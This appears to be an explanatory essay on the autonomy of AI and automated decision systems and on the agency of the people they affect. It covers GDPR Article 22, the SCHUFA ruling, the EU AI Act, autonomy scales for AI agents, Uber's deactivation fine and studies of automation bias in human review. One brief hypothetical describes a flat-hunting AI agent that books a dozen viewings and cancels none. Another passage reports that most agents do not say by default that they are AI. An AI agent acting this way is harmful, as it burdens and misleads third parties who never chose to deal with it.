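# The autonomy of AI systems and the agency of the people they affect

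## What AI autonomy and personal agency mean

The autonomy of an AI system is how far it decides and acts without a person taking part. Personal agency is a person's ability to understand, contest and opt out of decisions that affect them. Both are involved when a lender lets a scoring model turn down applications, when an employer lets software rank CVs, or when somebody sends an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages) to do a task on the web. Lawmakers have been writing rules for cases like the first two since the 1970s, but they did not have AI agents in mind.

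### Autonomy and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy does not simply follow from its capability, meaning what it can do. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without user involvement, which makes it something a developer chooses. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking its results.

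Credit scoring, a much older technology, also shows that a simple system can be given a lot of autonomy. A credit agency puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. The statistics are simple, yet a lender can let the result decide a loan application without anyone reading the file. Since autonomy doesn't rise automatically with capability, it makes sense to ask how much to allow, and whoever decides can be held accountable.

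Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. This limits their definition of autonomy, because an agent that checks each step with its user counts as barely autonomous even if the people its actions affect had no part in the process. They also use "agency" for both software and people, to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but the word is more useful when it refers only to people.

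### What a person needs in order to have agency

Understanding means knowing that a system was used in a decision, what information it used and how that information led to the result. Contesting means getting someone to review the decision, with a real possibility of reversal. Opting out means declining an automated decision, normally so that a person decides instead.

Each of these is weaker without the others. An applicant who doesn't know which data counted can still appeal, but has to guess what to argue. A person who never learns that software made the decision cannot opt out of it. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a legal analysis of the EU's first rule on the subject, describes a bank's automated service that offers a customer a loan on terms that look good. The program has ignored some details of the customer's life that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better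 terms. A right to appeal would not help this customer, who is satisfied with the offer and has no reason to question it.

### The user, the person decided about and the outsider

How much agency someone has depends a good deal on where they stand in relation to the system.

The user of an AI agent directs it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The user chose the task and can correct the agent's plan or abandon the task. If the agent goes wrong, the user is at least in a position to notice.

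Other people encounter an AI system because a deployer, the organisation using it, makes decisions about them with it. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes the case of a German woman identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the erasure of some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. OQ had some agency because she could challenge SCHUFA's response, but the process was still going on five years later. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, the commissioner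 rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

An outsider neither directs the system nor deals with its deployer. Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to find a flat, and the agent writes to forty landlords, books a dozen viewings and cancels none of them. The landlords did not choose the agent and have no account with the company that runs it. They may not know that an AI wrote to them. They need a way to find out whose agent it was and make it stop. An appeal against a decision would not help them much, because nobody has refused them anything.

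The boundaries are not always clear. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act describes a recruitment agency whose tool searches social media, job boards and CV databases for people who match a recruiter's criteria. The agency has in effect made a decision about everyone the tool passes over, but these people never applied for anything and know as little about the decision as any outsider.

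Another of the Commission's examples shows how one system can increase one person's agency while reducing another's. A tool scores and ranks job candidates, and recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations. The recruiter can get through far more applications and still makes the final decision. The candidate may be ranked low or excluded because of gender or disability, and may never see the score, which is a primary input to that decision. A human is in control of this system, but the recruiter's power to override it does not by itself give the candidate any agency. The employer could give candidates some agency back, without taking any from the recruiter, by sending them their scores and inviting corrections.

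### What deployers gain and what people may lose

Deployers want autonomy for its speed, consistency and low cost per case. A scoring model can refuse a loan within minutes and applies the same rule to every applicant. The EU's data protection authorities acknowledged gains in efficiency and resources in their 2017 draft guidelines but warned of significant risks to people's rights, as Matheson reported in *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. The European Banking Federation (EBF) went further in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), arguing that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make them fairer and more accurate. The federation had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may well be right about some decisions. However, a faulty rule applied consistently repeats its fault in every case. Even a correct refusal can leave an applicant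 with no idea of the reason and nobody to tell about a mistake in the file. When the European Commission first proposed an EU rule in 1990, it objected, in a passage Bygrave quotes, that reliance on data profiles "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes". This objection is about agency, so making profiles more accurate does not resolve it.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

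The legal rule began in France. The final text of the 1978 data protection law, the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing a judgment of human conduct even partly on an automated profile of the person. Government bodies and private firms could use such a profile as long as it was not their only basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Article 26 let people object, for legitimate reasons, to the processing of their data, except in public-sector files that the government had exempted. The law therefore already gave people ways to understand and contest automated results, and a weaker right to opt out of data processing.

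Few countries copied it. Bygrave lists only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992. In 1995 the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to grant a right of this kind. Article 15 covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them. The decisions also had to be based solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The article made an exception for contracts if the person got the contract they had asked for or had suitable protection, such as a chance to put their point of view. It made another for decisions authorised by a law that also protected the person's interests.

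The Commission's 1992 commentary on the draft would have let lenders approve loans on a score alone. Where the score was negative, they might withhold a final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This difference is sensible because applicants who get the loan rarely need the protection. The adopted text was more complicated. Bygrave counted four conditions, all of which had to hold for the right to apply, and compared the right to a house of cards. On his reading, it did not cover a cash machine refusing a withdrawal because the account was empty, but it did cover an automated refusal based on the customer's payment history.

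The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions, on three conditions:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, including profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). A token human review does not take a decision outside the rule, though how much review does is a hard question.
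3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. For the "similarly significant" kind, recital 71 in the regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

OQ's case depended on the first condition, even though it looks trivial. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain its scoring to her, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information. The German court that referred the case pointed to this gap, and the CJEU closed it. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a score can itself be an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

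Three exceptions allow a deployer to make a solely automated decision: if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The contract exception is potentially wide, since loans, jobs and insurance policies are all contracts, and its scope depends heavily on how "necessary" is interpreted. Deployers can base these decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in place.

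A deployer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people ask for a human to step in, put their side of the case, and contest the outcome. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply suitable safeguards. The right to contest and the consent exception were both new in the text. The article does not mention an explanation of the decision. Recital 71 does, but people have to look to Articles 13 to 15, which oblige organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The article therefore does more to help people contest a decision than to help them understand it. Its future wording is also in dispute, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the bill to amend the GDPR had not yet reached final negotiations.

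### The AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many of the same decisions by putting demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use, and *Annex III* of the Act lists these uses under eight areas, including education, policing, migration and the courts. Under employment, it lists filtering job applications, allocating tasks based on personal traits, and decisions on promotion or dismissal. Under essential services, it lists eligibility for public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, and credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble, credit scoring is included because credit scores determine people's access to money and to services such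 as housing, electricity and telecommunications.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Article 22 stops applying once a human really makes the decision, whereas the Commission classes the candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems*. But the European Union does not allow this exemption for any listed system that profiles people. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers profile them, so few of these tools should be exempt.

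The requirements are not yet in effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the EU published an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moved the date for the Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems in regulated products got until August 2028, a year later than planned according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

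The amendment also sets out a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could qualify. Candidates it assesses would still have the protection of Article 22 if they could show that no human really made the decision.

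## Scales for measuring how much autonomy a system has

Most scales of autonomy grade a system by how much of the work a human still does. Engineers have used scales like these since the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted them to AI agents.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that search the seabed and pick up objects while an operator controls them from a distance. A computer can take over part of that work, and their ten levels describe how much. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels roughly like this:

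1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears about it.
10. It does everything and ignores the human.

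The step from level 5 to level 6 matters far more than the step from level 2 to level 3, because at level 5 the computer does nothing if the operator is away, while at level 6 it goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

The scale also covers only two parties, the computer and its operator. That was reasonable for picking things up off the seabed, which was unlikely to affect many other people.

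### Four functions instead of one

A single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the job into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and graded the automation of each from low to high. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

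The candidate-ranking tool in the European Commission's guidance shows why it is useful to rate the four parts separately. The tool gets a 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale because a recruiter makes the final decision. On the four-part scale, it rates high on analysis and low on choosing. The analysis matters most to an applicant ranked 300th, because the recruiter may never open their file.

The car industry uses the SAE levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 that describes what the driver still has to do and includes no role for pedestrians. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as evidence that a scale of this kind can support regulation.

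### Five roles for the user of an agent

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after what the user does. They change only the design of the interaction from one level to the next. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and gets the same request about the economic impact of generative AI.

At **level 1, operator**, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. The user controls the whole workflow, and the agent does nothing without a request or approval. The agent can still fail to notice that a choice needs the user's judgement, such as which of two data sources is more reliable, and make that choice itself.

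**Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They then divide the work, with the agent reading reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance when it gets stuck in an endless search or invents references. Delegating can be difficult because users have to learn what the agent does well, and handing a half-finished task back and forth can be awkward. Feng and colleagues put Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, at this level despite its name.

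At **level 3**, the user acts as a consultant. The agent leads the planning and works for long stretches, asking the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take over. An agent that consults the user at the wrong moment gets poor advice, and one late change can force many others.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It stops only when it needs a password, hits a failure it can't get around or reaches one of the actions that require approval, some of which the user can specify in advance. For example, a level 4 agent picks a format for the final report and asks the user to approve it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Users may start approving everything without reading it, and the agent may not recognise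 that an action is consequential. Stored passwords also make the agent a more attractive target for attackers.

At **level 5 (observer)**, the agent works alone to the end and finds its own way around obstacles. The user can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch. Small errors can build up over many steps. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see a possible case for level 5 in sealed test environments or where developers can show that users make the results worse.

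Others have used these levels, but not always with the same meaning. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required at least level 2 for the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They described this requirement as doing most tasks independently while relying on the user for critical decisions, which sounds closer to level 3 or 4. Readers therefore can't tell much from a "level 2" label alone about what the user can still do.

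### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues hold that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), by contrast, treats autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance.

Two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil suggest that Feng and colleagues are right. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades each system from 1 to 5 on its capability and on the autonomy the company permits. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and run a whole repair (capability 4), but staff supervise it and approve consequential steps (autonomy 3), because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (capability 3) but only gives advice (autonomy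 2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

In this scheme, a system's capability sets its maximum level of autonomy. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable, they choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

Limiting a system's autonomy according to its capability makes sense as advice, but deployers don't always respect the limit. Zheng and colleagues give a simple pattern-recognition model the lowest capability grade and therefore the lowest permitted autonomy, where a human starts every task and corrects the errors. A lender that refuses loans on a credit score alone goes well past that limit.

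### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, non-profit or company, would test the agent privately, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although minor updates might go through a faster renewal.

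Certificates would help testers decide what to examine, which might be long-term planning in a level 5 agent and how a level 3 agent decides when to consult the user. They would also help anyone building a team of agents, since a team of only level 1 agents would do nothing until it received instructions.

In the proposed test, a tester first runs the agent on a task with no help, and if it scores above a set threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes. The grade reflects the least help with which it succeeds. But an agent can fail the first round because its developer built it to wait for approval, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. The test can give both agents the same grade, even though Feng and colleagues want to keep an agent's design separate from its ability.

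A lower grade may also offer less protection than it appears to. In one example, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent cannot. But if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user to do so, the risks are similar.

### A second axis for what the system can do

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, put a version of Feng and colleagues' levels on one axis and add a second axis for what they call agency. By this they mean what the system can perceive and change, not what a person can do, so "reach" is a clearer name.

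At reach 1, a system works only from material it is given. At reach 2, it can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At reach 3, it can also read outside sources but not change them. At reach 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending case note. At reach 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final entries in an official record.

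Safin and Balta argue that the more a system works alone, the less it should be able to change, because humans have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. An agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries can run almost unsupervised, but one that files contracts on its own is much harder to justify. The curves they use to illustrate this are a sketch not based on measurements, but the argument is sound.

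These scales also classify reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approved it. A payment, for example, is just as hard to recover if an official signed it off. A designer can reduce a system's reach by having it write drafts that become final only after a separate step.

But how easy an action is to undo depends on who is affected. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers left out human approval once the classifier was accurate enough, and only doubtful items now go to an expert. Safin and Balta put these emails at reach 4, partly because a colleague who receives the wrong document can correct the mistake. An email mistakenly telling someone that their benefit has stopped would be much harder to put right.

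### Grading a system that screens benefit claims

Suppose a council uses a system to screen housing benefit claims. The system fetches each claimant's earnings from tax records, compares them with the claim form, plans any further checks and drafts a decision. A caseworker clicks to approve the draft. The system then enters the decision in the official record and sends the claimant a letter.

A year later, the council stops requiring a caseworker's click to refuse claims that are clearly over the income limit. The system refuses these automatically, and caseworkers get a list of them afterwards. Unclear claims still go to a caseworker first. The table shows grades for the original system and the new automatic refusals.

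| Scale | Caseworker approves every decision | Clear refusals are automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gathering, analysing and doing: high; choosing: medium | All four high |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Closest to level 5, observer |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, reach 5 | Autonomy 5, reach 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability 3, permitted autonomy 3 | Autonomy 4, above the maximum for capability 3 |

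The four-part scale is the most informative about the original system. The caseworker makes the choice but relies on information the system gathered and analysed. If the tax record is out of date, the caseworker may well approve a wrong decision. Reach stays at 5 in both columns because the caseworker's click doesn't make a refusal any easier to undo.

The claimant has no role in either column. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is the council or its caseworker. The claimant's form starts the process, which could make the claimant a user in a looser sense, but none of the five roles fits because the claimant doesn't direct the system, share its work, advise it, approve its actions or watch its logs.

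Suppose a claimant's tax record still shows a job she lost in March. Under both arrangements she sends in a form and is refused, even though most of the autonomy grades differ. If the council showed her the earnings figure before the decision and let her correct it, she would be much better off, but the grades would stay the same.

The same feature does affect the autonomy grade when the applicant is the user. Safin and Balta describe a tool that matches people's projects with public funding. Before searching, it shows applicants the profile it has built from their description, including the amount and location, and lets them correct it. This check lowers the tool's grade from 5 to 4 at that step.

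### What a scale would need to cover affected people

A scale that covered affected people would need a separate grade for their agency. For the housing benefit claimant, it could record:

- **Understanding:** whether she learns that a system was involved, which earnings figure it used and how that figure led to the refusal.
- **Contesting:** who can reverse the refusal, how long that takes and whether she receives any money in the meantime.
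- **Opting out:** whether she can have a caseworker decide instead, and how much longer she would have to wait.

This grade should stay separate from the system's autonomy. An automatic refusal that the claimant can get reversed within two days may do her less harm than one that a hurried caseworker approved and nobody will review. A single combined score would hide that difference. The scale would also need to record who bears the burden of undoing a decision. Safin and Balta mention that reversing a final filing may require an appeal, but their grade doesn't depend on who has to bring it. Zheng and colleagues tie permitted autonomy to the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept, which leaves out what the people affected would accept.

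Outsiders first need to know that they are dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues record how 30 agents identify themselves, as well as their approval requirements and emergency stops. They found that most of the agents do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI.

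## When a human reviewer really decides

In the housing benefit example, a caseworker had to approve every refusal before it took effect. Article 22 stops applying once a human really decides, so a council has a reason to require this approval even if the caseworker never changes a decision.

To prevent this, regulators look for meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the authority, time and information to change the outcome. They assume that such a reviewer will catch a good share of the system's mistakes, but studies testing this assumption have had mixed results.

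### The rule against token review

Matheson reported that the EU's data protection authorities, in their 2017 draft guidelines, gave rubber-stamping computer-generated profiles as an example of a review that doesn't count. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the authorities said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. The housing benefit claimant with the outdated tax record could add something only if the council gave her the chance before it decided.

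The Dutch data protection authority returned to the question in draft guidance in 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the draft called for reviewers who have real authority to overrule the system and use that authority when a case warrants it. Neither set of guidelines fixes a minimum time per case or number of reversals, so a regulator has to judge from the company's records and its staff's accounts of how they work.

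### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

The token-review rule concerns the person who signs the decision. In OQ's case, the CJEU looked at an earlier step, the score that SCHUFA produced for lenders.

The court considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the effect on the applicant, the German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and the court treated SCHUFA's calculation of it as the decision.

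After this ruling, a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee signs the refusal. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A company therefore needs to meet one of the three exceptions before it starts making automated decisions.

The ruling leaves many intermediate cases unresolved. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on that score, but the court did not say what would follow if the bank refused six in ten of them. The ruling also dealt with a score that one company sends to another. An employer whose recruiters nearly always follow a ranking tool it built itself is in a different legal position, although the rule against token review may well lead to the same result.

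The court's test measures how much a score influences the bank, not how accurate it is. An accurate score that banks rightly follow is therefore more likely to count as a decision than an inaccurate one they mostly ignore. This makes sense for a rule meant to protect agency.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scoring systems. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and a Berlin court that in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before site visits. The next cases may involve recruitment, since EU regulators plan an action on it in 2027.

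### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, which was extended in 2021, covered what Uber told its drivers, where it sent their data, and how it disconnected them from the platform. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in July 2024 for sending data outside the EU. It ruled on the disconnections after issuing both fines.

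Uber temporarily blocked drivers when its systems found signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete them. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily and then permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber.

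The authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros in August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds, the automated decisions and the failure to tell drivers enough about them. It adds that Uber has stopped both violations. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The authority calculated Uber's fine as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover, so the amount reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

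Uber disputes both the findings and the amount of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

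The figure of 126 covers only drivers Uber removed over ratings in one year. It leaves out those removed over ratings in other years and everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has not published a total for all the drivers affected. The two sides disagree about whether a person looked at the permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

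Drivers are paid by the trip, so even a brief suspension costs them money. A driver blocked on Friday evening and reinstated on Monday loses the weekend's fares. A review after a complaint can restore the account, but preventing the loss would have required someone to check the decision on Friday. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, made this point when she said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

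The case won't help much in deciding how much human review is enough. The authority found no human involvement at all, so it didn't have to decide whether a supervisor who cleared fifty suspensions an hour would have satisfied the law. The rule may also change before another case raises that question. According to PPC Land, the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 says explicitly that a company may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision.

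### California's duty to corroborate

California has tried to spell out what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Act bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, which no other US state does, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate its output.

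If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker. This gives a conscientious reviewer real power, but the rule is weaker on what counts as corroboration. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the reviewer may use the data that went into the output "or other relevant supporting information". The firm expects managers to consult personnel files, evaluations, work product and witnesses, but under the quoted wording, the data that went into the output might be enough.

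Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer whose scanner was idle for 90 minutes a day. A manager checks the scanner log, sees the same figure and confirms the recommendation. The log is correct, but the scanner had a faulty battery, which both the packer and the shift supervisor knew. An earlier version of the bill would have made the mistake easier to catch. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information.

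The word "primarily" is also open to dispute. An employer can say the score was one consideration among several, in which case it has no duty to corroborate anything. Workers will find this hard to challenge because the law gives them no right to sue. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The civil penalty is $500, though the commissioner can also order an employer to reinstate a worker. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties.

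An older dispute at Amazon shows why a supervisor's power to override a system doesn't guarantee that a human really decides. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that no system fired people automatically and that supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true if supervisors had that power but rarely used it. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year, but that figure doesn't show how many dismissals supervisors stopped.

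### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

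Article 14 also requires the supplier to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system produces. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

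Being aware of automation bias may not help reviewers much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many with pilots and control-room operators, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They distinguished between missing a problem because the system raised no alarm and following wrong advice despite having evidence against it. The caseworker who approves a refusal based on an old tax record could be making either mistake, depending on what else is in the file.

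### Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he thought, the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and shift blame to front-line staff. He wanted to require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before using an algorithm. Most of the evidence Green used came from other settings, but researchers have since run experiments much closer to the decisions these policies cover.

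The most relevant study comes from the EU's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated by gender or one designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although the participants' own prejudices still had some effect.

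Interviews afterwards help explain this. Participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employer could supply that guidance fairly cheaply. The result is still a problem for any law that treats professional review as a safeguard against discrimination, because decisions improved when the system was replaced but not when a professional checked it.

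*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and signalled race through names and affiliations. With no AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some went along even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants were members of the public working online, with less at stake than a recruiter and no colleagues to answer to, so the 90% figure may not apply in a real office. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study didn't resist biased advice either.

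In both experiments, a reviewer looking at one case had little chance of noticing the bias, because preferring one qualified candidate to another looks reasonable on its own. The bias shows up only across hundreds of cases. Medical cases are a cleaner test because each has a right answer that the reviewer could in principle find.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced readers much less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

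Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in AI would keep doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group whose advice had no errors. The study is small, and a working system would give wrong advice on far fewer than half its cases. The course did not stop the physicians from being misled, which fits what Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded 15 years earlier.

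Other studies are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and compared how people treated the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. However, a caseworker who defers equally to both can still approve a wrong refusal.

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined the records and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding the recommendation could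 require a supervisor's approval. The staff evidently used other information, including what the caller had just told them.

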